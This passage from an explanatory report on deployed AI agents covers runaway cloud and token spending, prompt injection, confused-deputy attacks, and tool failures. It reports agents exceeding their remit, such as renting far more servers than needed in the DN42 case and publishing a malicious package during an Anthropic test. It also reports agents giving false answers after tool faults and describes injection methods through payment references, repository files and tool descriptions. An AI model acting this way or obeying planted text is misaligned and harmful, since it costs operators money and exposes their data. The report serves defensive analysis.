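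Ordinary variation of this size would almost never produce a 30-fold gap, so a few tasks or runs must behave very differently from the rest. Smékal's experiment was unlikely to catch them because its 2,700 runs tested one model on only five tasks, and the model solved four of those tasks at least 98% of the time. Runs that go badly wrong are probably more common on tasks the agent can't do. A deployer can cover ordinary variation by budgeting two or three times the usual cost, but it also needs a way to stop the rare extreme run.

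Spending more on a run doesn't seem to produce better work. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost and compared how often they succeeded. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off or fell. In the most expensive runs, the agents viewed and edited the same files over and over. Cutting off an expensive run could still lose a success, since an agent may spend more because it took a wrong turn early, and some of those runs do recover. But a deployer has little reason to expect a better result from a run that has cost far more than usual.

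Agents' estimates of their own token use are unreliable. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the problem and predict its token use before starting. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, which means that the predictions accounted for at most about 15% of the variation. The models also consistently guessed too low. Two of the older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task, although GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much. Experts' estimates of how long a problem will take aren't a good substitute. Among problems that experts thought would take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

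A cheap trial run makes cost predictions more accurate. Smékal varied the detail of the task instructions and the model's reasoning effort, then predicted the cost of each combination on a task new to the predictor. The typical error was 161% with no trial and 36% after one trial run costing eleven cents. To cover the actual cost nine times out of ten, a deployer would have to budget 1.9 times the predicted cost. Reducing a full specification to a short description of the user's problem raised the cost by about 30% on average, and by 115% on one task, but clear instructions did not make repeated runs more consistent.

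Forecasts improve further once a run is under way. Ouyang and colleagues trained their system on records of earlier runs and had it update its forecast after each call to the model. Across six models and four sets of tasks, its errors during a run were on average 28% smaller than those of the best competing method, though its forecasts before the run started were 2% worse. With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench problems, its typical error fell from 144,000 tokens at the start to 80,000 during the run.

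Ouyang and colleagues also replayed recorded runs under different budget rules. A rule based on updated forecasts used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting the same share of runs finish. Agents in a replay can't react to the budget, so a live trial might turn out differently. An unavoidable weakness of the approach is that the forecast becomes useful only after the agent has spent some of the money.

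### Loss is rate multiplied by time

Deployers can't predict the bill well, so they depend on noticing a problem quickly. The loss from a runaway agent is its rate of spending multiplied by the time until someone stops it, so a deployer can reduce the loss by lowering either one.

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise the kind of routing used in the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an agent asked the network's administrators for help joining so that it could index the network. Lan Tian (2026) reproduces the request in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent wrote that its instructions did not allow it to write code in repositories, and that its operator had set a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. So the operator had restricted the agent's ability to write code but had left it free to rent servers.

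According to InfoQ, the agent decided that the job needed five large servers with 48 processors each, plus supporting services, and rented them. It then applied its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole arrangement. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

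A bill of $6,531 over 24 hours averages about $272 an hour. Spending continues until the charges appear, somebody looks at them, and everything is shut down. According to InfoQ, AWS's cost data can run up to 24 hours late, and its budget alerts use the same data. A delay that long would cover the entire bill, so even an operator who checked the cost page constantly might not have stopped the spending any sooner.

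However, AWS also keeps a log of actions, which records a server's creation within minutes. If the operator had set an alert on that log and responded within 15 minutes, the loss at the same rate would have been $68.

The spending rate was probably not constant, since the agent kept adding machines. If the rate starts at zero and climbs steadily, the total loss grows with the square of the time, so stopping the agent in half the time reduces the loss by three quarters. Token spending grows in a similar way as the context gets longer. Outsiders may also have raised the rate in the DN42 case. Lan Tian's account includes sections headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", so the agent may not have overspent entirely on its own.

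Time mattered even more in two other cases from 2026. An AWS customer trying out Claude Opus through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, expected to pay a few hundred dollars. He relied on Cost Anomaly Detection, an AWS tool that sends alerts about unusual spending. No alert came, his free credits ran out without warning, and about a month later he received an invoice for some $30,000. AWS billed Claude through its Marketplace, which the tool did not cover. The Register's *Bedrock and a hard place* notes that AWS's documentation mentioned the exclusion but did not make clear that it applied to Claude. AWS replied that its AWS Budgets tool would have covered the spending.

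AWS (2026) closed this gap on 19 August, when it extended Cost Anomaly Detection to Claude and other third-party models on Bedrock, with no set-up required. The tool only sends alerts, which somebody still has to read.

Amazon took longer than its customer to notice a problem. The Next Web, following a report in the Financial Times, describes an internal Amazon job that used Claude to match author records with product listings. The job failed and cost $1.8 million, 860% over budget, and nobody noticed the problem for five months. It may have been a simple batch process rather than an agent, but costs add up the same way in both.

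| Case | Loss | Time until somebody noticed | Average rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins's weekend of coding | $1,000 | A weekend | About $20 |
| Claude on Bedrock | About $30,000 | About a month | About $42 |
| DN42 | $6,531, later reduced | About a day | About $272 |
| Amazon's author matching | $1.8 million | Five months | About $490 |
| Stolen AWS keys (theft) | $14,000 | A day | About $583 |

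The averages are rough because they assume even spending over the whole period. By these averages, Amazon's job cost less than twice as much per hour as the DN42 agent, but it lost about 275 times as much money, mainly because it ran about 150 times as long. The Bedrock customer spent at less than a sixth of the DN42 rate and ended up with a bill more than four times as large. Slow overspending can cost more than a sudden spike, partly because no single day's spending looks alarming.

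Money is easier to get back than a deleted file, but only if the provider agrees, so the customer can't undo the harm alone. AWS forgave about 71% of the DN42 bill. Google refunded two of the customers in The Register's stories on stolen keys, while the Bedrock customer had received no refund when the podcast came out in May.

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary a lot, but all those cited here point to a steep fall. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found annual declines of between 10 and 1,000 times, depending on the level of performance, and another that found declines of about 25 times on one mathematics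 benchmark and only 3 times on a harder one.

Companies are spending more anyway. *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall* (Blake, 2026) reports that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures put business spending on AI at $176.8 billion by September 2026, 5.4 times the previous year's figure. This is an investor's estimate and the exact amount may be off, but there is little doubt that spending is rising.

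One reason is the switch from chatbots to agents. If an agent uses 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat, as in the study by Bai and colleagues, prices falling 13-fold a year would take nearly three years to offset the difference. The 13-fold figure also applies only to buyers who keep the same level of performance, and companies tend to buy better models instead. However, Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, told Nolan (2026), in *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs*, that customers worried about their bills were moving to cheaper open models. Lower token prices also don't reduce the cost of servers that an agent rents.

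Several large companies have found their budgets too small. Uber used up its annual Claude Code budget in four months (Axios, *Revenge of the AI bubble*, 2026) and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month (Landymore, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, 2026). Apple cut the daily allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200 in October (Blake, *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*, 2026). In a survey by the software company Cloudera, 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans this year because of token costs (Kelly, *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, 2026).

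This is good evidence that companies underestimated their AI bills, but much weaker evidence that agents' spending is out of control. Uber's budget could have run out in April even if every run had done what an engineer wanted at a reasonable price. The remedy for that is a better forecast, or a decision about what the work is worth. An allowance per employee helps with a runaway agent only if it is a hard cap that ends the run once the allowance is spent.

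*Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026), however, argues that companies should not ration employees' AI use, because they can recover from overspending next quarter but not from being left behind. Amazon could afford to take this view, since its failed job and two smaller overruns together cost less than 0.1% of one month's sales. It described them as isolated examples from a period of experimentation. Jenkins also considers the occasional surprise bill acceptable.

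That is a reasonable position for a large company deciding how much AI to use. It is less help to the DN42 operator, whose original bill would have paid for the $5 server for more than a century. It also doesn't justify letting a failed job run for five months, since Amazon could have experimented just as boldly if someone had checked the bill in the first week.

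## Security vulnerabilities in agents that hold credentials and read untrusted text

An attacker can influence an agent through the text it reads. The model receives its whole context, from the company's instruction to the bank's payment references, as a single sequence of tokens, so anyone who writes a payment reference writes part of the input that determines what the ledger agent does next.

Harnesses usually mark which text comes from the company and which from a tool, and AI firms train models to give some sources priority over others. But a model learns to follow those marks from examples, so it follows them usually but not always. Databases once had a similar problem, where an attacker could type part of a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed values separately, so that the database never treats a value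 as a command, but a language model has no such separation inside it.

MCP, the standard that connects agents to outside tools, doesn't supply the separation either. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to systems built on the protocol, point out that a model chooses tools by reading descriptions that each server's author wrote in free text, which the protocol does not check. An outsider can thus reach the context through the description of a tool as well as through the data it returns. (The author can also change a description after the company has approved the tool.)

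Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though the two can overlap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "jailbreaking" for getting a model to break its safety policies, and "indirect prompt injection" for hiding instructions in a document, email, web page or tool result that the application later passes to the model. An injected instruction need not ask for anything a safety policy forbids. For example, an attacker might plant a request to email the March invoices to a new address. The same request would be harmless if the accountant had made it, and the model has trouble telling who wrote it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little to stop many injections.

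A planted instruction can also affect later runs, even after the original document is gone, if the agent copies it into the notes it keeps between runs. The attacker therefore needs to succeed only once to influence many runs.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. An outsider who puts an instruction in a payment reference has no password for the ledger, but the agent that reads the reference does. If the agent follows the instruction, the database accepts the query because the password is valid and the query is permitted. Every component except the model has worked as intended, and the log records a change made by the company's own agent.

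In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a column on the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the Korean lawyer 이 (2026) argues that a company needs to do more than confirm who has connected to its systems, because a successful login doesn't show that the company allows the work being done under it. He adds that under Korean privacy law, using a well-known firm's AI doesn't excuse a company from its duty to protect personal data.

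People can also be confused deputies, tricked into misusing their authority. Fraudsters were sending false invoices to accounts departments long before there were AI agents. But a clerk who gets an odd request may ring the supplier to check, and a fraudster who fools one clerk has to start again with the next. Copies of an agent that run on the same model are likely to share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on the others.

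### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Agents are most vulnerable when they have access to private data, read untrusted content, and can communicate externally. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in a June 2025 post, which *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) cites. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send the private data out through the external channel. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

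Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which a developer's assistant could read the developer's private GitHub repositories and public ones, where anyone can contribute. A malicious file in a public repository redirected the assistant, which used another tool to send out private data. A sandbox didn't help, because the assistant used access the developer had given it. Shen and colleagues present this as a real attack, but it may have been researchers showing that the theft was possible, because the case is listed among published security advisories in a catalogue that also includes laboratory demonstrations.

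The combination is hard to spot because each tool can look safe on its own. The ledger agent might have one tool that reads payment references, another that looks up customers and a third that emails suppliers when an invoice is missing. A reviewer who approved each tool separately would have approved all three parts of the trifecta. Data can also leave through a web request, an error log that outsiders can read or a comment on a public page.

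Willison's rule addresses data theft, but an agent can also do serious damage without sending any data out. To redirect a supplier's payments, an attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted text and can edit bank details. Cutting off the agent's email and web access would protect the customer list but would not prevent an attacker from redirecting payments.

### Three faults that need different repairs

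A prompt injection attack often depends on several weaknesses at once, though people who report one tend to blame the model. The model may be easy to mislead, a tool may have more access than the task needs, or somebody may have left a credential where the agent can find it. These weaknesses are independent, so fixing one leaves the others in place.

| Fault | Example in the ledger agent | What remains after repairing only this fault |
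|---|---|---|
| A model that outsiders can mislead | The agent follows an instruction in a payment reference | An honest mistake can still do all the damage the agent's access allows |
| A tool with too much access | The database tool can change bank details, though the job is to correct dates and amounts | Planted text can still falsify dates and amounts |
| A credential within reach | The password for the bank's website sits in a file the agent can open | The agent can still misuse the tools the company meant it to have |

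The deletion at PocketOS involved two of these faults but no attacker. The agent had access to a credential, and that credential allowed more than its owner realised. Even a model immune to prompt injection could still have deleted the database.

Shen and colleagues also list these faults separately, as prompt injection, excessive permissions, stolen credentials and the confused deputy. They group threats by the kind of repair each needs. Planted instructions require isolating outside text within the host application, excessive permissions require rules that software enforces while the agent runs, and stolen credentials require stronger proof of identity. A company that responds to an injection only by buying a better text filter is working on just one of these threats.

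### How much of the risk is excess access?

Goel, who works at Microsoft, argues that many of the risks in cloud-hosted agents come from excess access rather than new kinds of flaw. He studies agents that run in privileged execution environments, which are computers or containers that already hold credentials, network connections and permissions. An agent that starts there inherits all of these, whether or not its task needs them. Goel calls this inherited power "ambient authority".

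One classification has six categories of risk, which can overlap. An agent may have more capable tools than its purpose requires, or inherit authority from the environment it runs in. It may expose a secret indirectly, such as when a failed job prints a password in an error log. It may change a file or setting that affects other programs long after its run has ended. Prompt injection is another category, and the last is chains of tool calls that are safe individually but harmful together.

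Three scenarios show how these combine. In one, a coding agent needs a command line to run tests, and its environment also holds passwords and a network connection. Any command the agent runs can use them, including one that a stranger suggested in a project's documentation. Goel accepts that the agent needs the command line, but objects to the access that comes with it.

Another agent works in a sandbox but can start a company's release pipeline, the automated system that tests new code and puts it into service. The pipeline runs outside the sandbox with passwords for live systems, so the agent can use it to do things the sandbox was supposed to prevent.

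The remaining scenario is a company-wide assistant that reads source code and internal services under the company's own credentials. An employee who is not allowed to open a project can ask the assistant to fetch it, which makes the assistant a confused deputy even without injection. Goel suggests limiting the assistant to the permissions of whoever is asking. This would stop that employee but would do less against planted text, because the assistant could read the text while working for someone with legitimate access and follow its instructions using that person's permissions.

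Goel also ran a small experiment with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, so the results do not describe current models. The agent could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. Goel ran each of four tests ten times without a defence and ten times with one, 80 runs in all. He counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by using a powerful tool it didn't need or by exposing a secret.

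| What the test looked for | Defence | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the command line when file tools would do | A shorter list of allowed tools | 40% | 0% |
| Following instructions planted in project files | A filter on the content | 90% | 50% |
| Exposing secrets left in the environment | Removing the secrets | 100% | 0% |
| Running pipeline scripts that send secrets out | Checking scripts against a policy | 100% | 0% |

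Limiting what the agent can access and do appears to work completely, while filtering the text works about half the time. The defences that worked reduced the agent's success at its actual task only in the command-line test, from 70% to 60%. Checking the pipeline scripts shortened the runs, but the content filter added about 54 minutes because the agent kept trying to get around the blocked text.

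However, ten clean runs are too few to rule out a sizeable failure rate. An agent that misbehaved a quarter of the time would still produce ten in a row about once in eighteen tries. The fall from nine unsafe runs to five is even weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven if the filter had no effect. Goel says he meant the experiment to illustrate the risks, not to measure how common they are.

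The experiment also does not compare the two explanations fairly, because Goel gave the agent secrets it did not need and then showed that removing them stopped the leaks. He assumes from the start that agents have more authority than they need and that the underlying software works as designed, so he was bound to find that excess access was a leading cause.

Even so, Goel's injection test supports him more than he claims. The share of runs that leaked a secret was identical to the share that were unsafe, at 90% without the filter and 50% with it. The harm was the leak, which could happen only because the agent had access to secrets. Goel tested only the filter. If he had put the secrets out of the agent's reach, the model would presumably have followed the planted text just as often but had much less to leak.

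Too few published studies look at access to settle the matter. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with ways of misleading the model through its input, such as prompt injection and jailbreaking. Only four (4.7%) dealt with the action side, such as misuse of tools and escape from a sandbox. Hossain and colleagues say this imbalance doesn't match real-world risk. They may be right, but the number of papers reflects what researchers chose to study, and it would be the same if the action side were safe.

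Unlike Goel, Shen and colleagues consider attacks through tool descriptions and documents a structurally new class, with no direct equivalent in classical software, because an attacker can steer the agent without touching any code. The old database attacks seem more similar than Shen and colleagues allow, since those attacks also turned data into commands. But language models still lack a dependable fix like the one found for databases, which is reason enough to treat the problem as new. Goel also leaves out ordinary software bugs, which matter too. Shen and colleagues cite a flaw in a widely used MCP connection package that let a malicious server run commands on a user's computer, and say it affected hundreds of thousands of developers' set-ups.

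Some agents need dangerous access to do their jobs. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, search its owner's private mail and send replies, so it needs all three parts of the trifecta. Likewise, if the company's ledger agent updates suppliers' bank details from their letters, a forged letter can exploit a permission the agent needs. A company can narrow such access, for instance by letting the assistant write only to known contacts, but at some point more safety means the agent can do less of its job.

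Goel's claim therefore explains how much damage an attack can do better than it explains how attackers get in. They get in through planted text, and the agent's access determines what they can take or break. The claim is also good advice about where to start, because a deployer can immediately revoke a password the agent doesn't need but has to wait for someone else to train a better model.

### Why a low success rate still matters

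Better models will follow planted instructions less often, but a low attack success rate may not solve the problem because attackers can try more than once. AI firms publish these rates in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and public competitions and government institutes also measure them. The rate is usually the share of attempts that worked.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

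1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The rates in the table are invented, and show how quickly the chance grows.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

If someone sends the company one doctored invoice a day for a year, a success rate of 1% per invoice gives them a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, and a rate of 0.1% gives them a 31% chance. Making the model ten times harder to fool is a real improvement, but it leaves odds that few finance directors would accept. Failed attempts also carry little risk for the attacker, since they may look like ordinary invoices with a strange note.

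Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula is most likely to understate the danger from attackers who learn from their failures and to overstate the danger from those who send the same text repeatedly. Suppose an attack can be worded in a hundred ways, of which one always works and the rest never do, so that the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who tries all hundred is certain to succeed, while one who keeps repeating a failed wording never will, but the formula gives both a 63% chance over a hundred attempts.

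Whether attempts succeed independently matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which company is compromised. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, one attempt on each of 10,000 companies produces ten successes on average, no matter how strongly the outcomes are correlated.

A published attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The same model could have a rate of 1% per attempt and 63% after a hundred attempts. The rate also depends on whether the testers could adapt their attacks, and whether they tested the model alone or with the filters and permission checks it has in use. For the same reasons, Goel's 90% and 50% can't be used to predict the rate for a late-2026 agent, which will have a different model and probably different defences.

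A deployer can also reduce the number of attempts to mislead the agent by limiting who can send it text. If the ledger agent reads only the amount and date of each payment, and not the free-text reference, nobody can use the reference to mislead it. If the agent has to read text from strangers, the company should assume that one of them will eventually mislead it, and decide in advance what it could access when that happens.

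### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange by trading volume. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. North Korea has denied it. AI was certainly involved in the theft, but it is difficult to say how much it mattered.

Attacks on agents differ from attacks that people carry out with agents. Someone who attacks an agent wants the authority that its owner has given it, while someone who attacks with an agent supplies the AI and has it do the work. In an example of the second kind that Google disclosed in September, intruders who had got into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. Taking passwords away from one's own agents does little to slow down attackers who bring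 their own AI. Attackers with AI can also make far more attempts on other people's agents, which raises *k* in the formula.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes the attack based on the exchange's own incident report. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had compromised. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who he worked with. In September, they approached a colleague who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews with a fake company, the colleague downloaded a coding test that infected his computer.

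On 20 October, the attackers used that computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to make the service that authorises transfers release the money. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies, including bitcoin. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, and Binance had promised to cover its customers' losses.

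In the dated timeline, the AI tool helped the hackers get from one engineer's computer to two others. They carried out the theft more than a week later with stolen credentials. Constantin therefore overstates the tool's role by opening with the claim that the hackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, nevertheless argues that the only new thing about the attack was that the victim had an AI tool, not that the attacker had AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he describes every other step as conventional, including the false recruiter, the malicious file, the reuse of credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says none of them needed a model. He also says this is the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can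 do with a company's own AI tools.

Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity during video calls, so he gains more from talk of fake interviews than of hijacked AI tools, which makes his emphasis on the AI tool a little more credible. But "none of it required a model" doesn't mean the attackers used no model, and other people suspect that they did. Writing the day before Binance published its report, 이 thought it likely that the thieves had used AI hacking tools, though nobody had confirmed it. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that hacks were running at that rate as AI helped attackers. His claim may well be true of the industry, but it isn't evidence about the October theft.

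It also isn't clear that anyone misled the AI tool. Segal says that the attacker used it "as part of reaching" two more engineers' computers. That could mean prompt injection, or that the attacker posed as an engineer and asked the tool for things the engineer was entitled to ask for. In the latter case, even perfect resistance to planted text would have made no difference. The tool would resemble Goel's company-wide assistant, which lets someone with a stolen account do more than the account alone would allow.

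Without the AI tool, the attackers would still have had a foothold on an engineer's computer and nine days to look for another route, and there is a good chance they would have found one. Removing the overly broad permission or the reused credentials might have stopped them, with or without AI. Of all the cases here, Binance fits Goel's argument best, because overly broad access contributed more to the damage than any flaw specific to language models.

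Binance cleaned up the June infection within its own systems, but the attackers kept what they had learned from it. Segal points to another reason companies may hear of such breaches late. An employee who suspects that a job interview infected a work computer has to admit to job hunting to report it. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance, but engineers at any company have the same incentive to stay quiet if they have been looking for other work. The longer they wait, the more time an intruder has to find out what the company's AI tools can reach.

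## Dependency failures: when something the agent relies on breaks or changes

The Binance theft began with a developer tool that attackers had compromised before an engineer downloaded it. Agents rely on tools, data and services that other people build and run, and these can also fail without an attacker. The ledger agent depends on a model run by an AI firm, a formatting tool from another company, the bank's data, the software packages in its harness, and a database password that still works. It may also depend on partners that run part of the system, such as a contractor that hosts the test copy of the ledger.

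These dependencies can fail in five ways:

| Failure | Example | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable: it does not respond, or refuses access | The bank's website is down, or the password has expired | An error, or nothing |
| Silently changed: it works differently and nobody tells the customer | The AI firm updates the model, and the new version books refunds as income | No sign of the change |
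| Returning wrong data | The bank's feed leaves out half of March's payments | A normal-looking result |
| Compromised: an attacker controls it | An update to a package in the harness sends the database password to a stranger | A normal-looking result |
| Wrongly set up by a partner | The contractor connects the test ledger to the live one | A false description of the system it is working in |

Only an unavailable dependency reliably produces an error. A silent change differs from wrong data because the new output may be correct but no longer match what the customer's system expects. When a partner sets something up wrongly, every component may work as designed, but the customer is mistaken about how they connect.

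Most of the failures that people report are easy to notice. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from the public code repositories of MCP servers. Of the failures they then reproduced, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing responses. But people can report only what they notice, so wrong results are probably more common than these figures suggest.

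### Looking for another way

When a conventional program crashes, somebody usually finds out. When a tool returns an error to an agent, the agent treats it as another result and chooses another step, which is a large part of why people use agents. For example, if the formatting tool is down, the ledger agent can reformat the dates itself.

But the new route may leave out something important. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that is supposed to scan a file and check an authorisation before uploading it. If the scanning service is down, the agent might use a different scanner, or it might upload the file without equivalent checks. The upload succeeds either way, and the person who asked for it may never learn which happened.

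Agents face such choices often because they make so many calls. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of agents under production-like stress, treats a failure rate of 5–10% per tool call as light. If each call has an independent 5% chance of failing, a run of 50 calls has a 92% chance of at least one failure.

### What agents do when researchers break their tools

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, then made a chosen tool fail in one of nine ways. Each task had another route to the right answer. In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents answered correctly 46% of the time, admitted failure or gave no result 37% of the time, and stated something false or unsupported 17% of the time. Results for five of the faults show how much depends on what the tool returns:

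| Fault | Correct | False or unsupported answer | Admitted failure or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, the tool returned only half the rows, and the agent reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, but that term is harsh because the agent correctly added up the data it received. The 38% figure is probably too low for agents that received incomplete data, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, it had nothing to remove.

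An ordinary script given half the rows would have made the same mistake. Agents do worse than scripts when a tool denies permission. A script would normally halt, but the agents gave a false or unsupported answer in 15% of those runs.

The greater danger in this experiment, however, was that agents accepted a bad result the first time they saw it. Looking for another way doesn't explain most of the false answers. In 91% of runs with missing or garbled data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once, and 28% of those runs ended in a false answer. When a tool kept failing visibly, agents that retried three or more times gave false answers only 7% of the time.

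In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, the type of fault explained 6% of the variation in false answers and the choice of model explained 4%. They conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but neither explained much. The choice of model had a large effect on whether agents got the right answer, with success ranging from 19% for the small Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents noticed a tool failure separately from whether they recovered from it. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading, in 1,920 trials. The agents treated an explicit error from a tool as a problem 91% of the time, compared with 59% for a plausible but wrong value. The 59% figure overstates how well they spotted wrong values, because they also reported problems in 27% of the trials where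 the tool had worked properly.

Only a missing tool clearly stopped agents from reaching the right end state. The end states of two fault-free runs of the same task matched 63% of the time, compared with 40% when a tool had disappeared and 60% when a value was wrong. The 60% figure can miss errors because Kraishan compared what the agents had changed, not what they told the user, so an agent that reported a wrong bank balance and changed nothing would pass.

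Other experiments also found that silent failures are harder to fix. *When Tools Fail* (2026), which tested agents on tasks with several possible routes, found recovery rates 37% lower for silent failures than for explicit errors. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found that retrying after timeouts raised its weakest agent's success rate from as low as 30% to 100%. Retrying a tool that returns out-of-date data, such as last week's exchange rate, only returns the same data, and with this kind of failure the agent succeeded only three or four times in ten, whatever remedy the researchers tried.

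Telling agents to check every result didn't help either. The two models that Kraishan gave this instruction noticed wrong values no more often than without it. Kaynar and colleagues had more success when they added a second, stronger model to watch for errors and ordinary code to compare the final answer with the tools' output. Correct answers rose from 46% to 56%, and false ones fell from 17% to 11%. But the code would probably have missed the error in the $32,000 total, because the total matched the rows the tool had returned.

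The evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents gave false answers 8 percentage points more often when they could not reason in writing first. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed problems 9 points less often than their ordinary counterparts. Kaynar's comparison is cleaner because it removed reasoning from the same agents, while Kraishan compared only three pairs of models, which may differ in other ways.

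Larger models may not be much better at handling faults. Iannillo and colleagues ran two open models from OpenAI, one six times the size of the other, on 25 tasks with three kinds of harness. Faults cut the average quality score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score. More than nine in ten of the faulty runs still finished, so a deployer that tracked only completion would have missed most of the damage. The researchers chose faults in proportion to public bug reports, which mostly describe persistent problems, so the drop shows performance under severe stress rather than under normal conditions.

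None of these three experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may notice more failures. Agents will probably still miss silent failures more often than visible ones, because an agent can't detect that half the rows are missing unless it has the expected row count from another source.

### When the model itself is unavailable

In all of these experiments, tools failed but the model kept running. If the AI firm's service goes down, the agent has no model to find a workaround, so the run stops. That is usually safer than improvising, but if the ledger agent has taken an amount out of one account and not yet added it to another, the books stay wrong until somebody completes the transfer. Databases can group such changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but there is no similar way to undo an email the agent has already sent.

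A harness can get through a short outage by retrying, but if the provider withdraws the model, the agent needs a different one. Anthropic withdrew a new model after a White House security directive, according to a headline that PBS ran alongside Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

Switching to a backup model during an outage keeps the agent working, but the backup takes over a half-finished run and may continue it quite differently without anyone noticing. In September 2026, Anthropic had nine of its models continue from the same points in recorded runs that had gone badly. From one of these points, Mythos 5 avoided the next harmful step about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always avoided it. From a point in another run, Opus 5 almost never avoided the harmful step, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. Deployers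 therefore can't assume that a newer backup will be more cautious in every situation, and should test it on unfinished runs as well as fresh ones.

### Tools and packages that change after approval

A tool's description can change after the tool is approved, and the model reads the new text on its next run. If the formatting tool's new description included an instruction to send each supplier's bank details "to improve accuracy", the ledger agent might well do so. The company can guard against this by keeping a copy of the approved description and blocking the tool if the text changes. This check wouldn't detect a change in what the tool does if its description stayed the same.

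The harness is built from software packages that strangers maintain. These packages rely on others, and many systems install new versions automatically. A compromised package runs with whatever access the harness has, so the attacker doesn't need to mislead the model. Pinning each package to a specific version prevents surprise updates but also delays security fixes.

In 2026, an AI agent published its own malicious package during a safety test at Anthropic, after a partner had misconfigured the test environment.

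### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security firm, supplied some of the environments. The instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access and put no limits on where a model could search. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access on.

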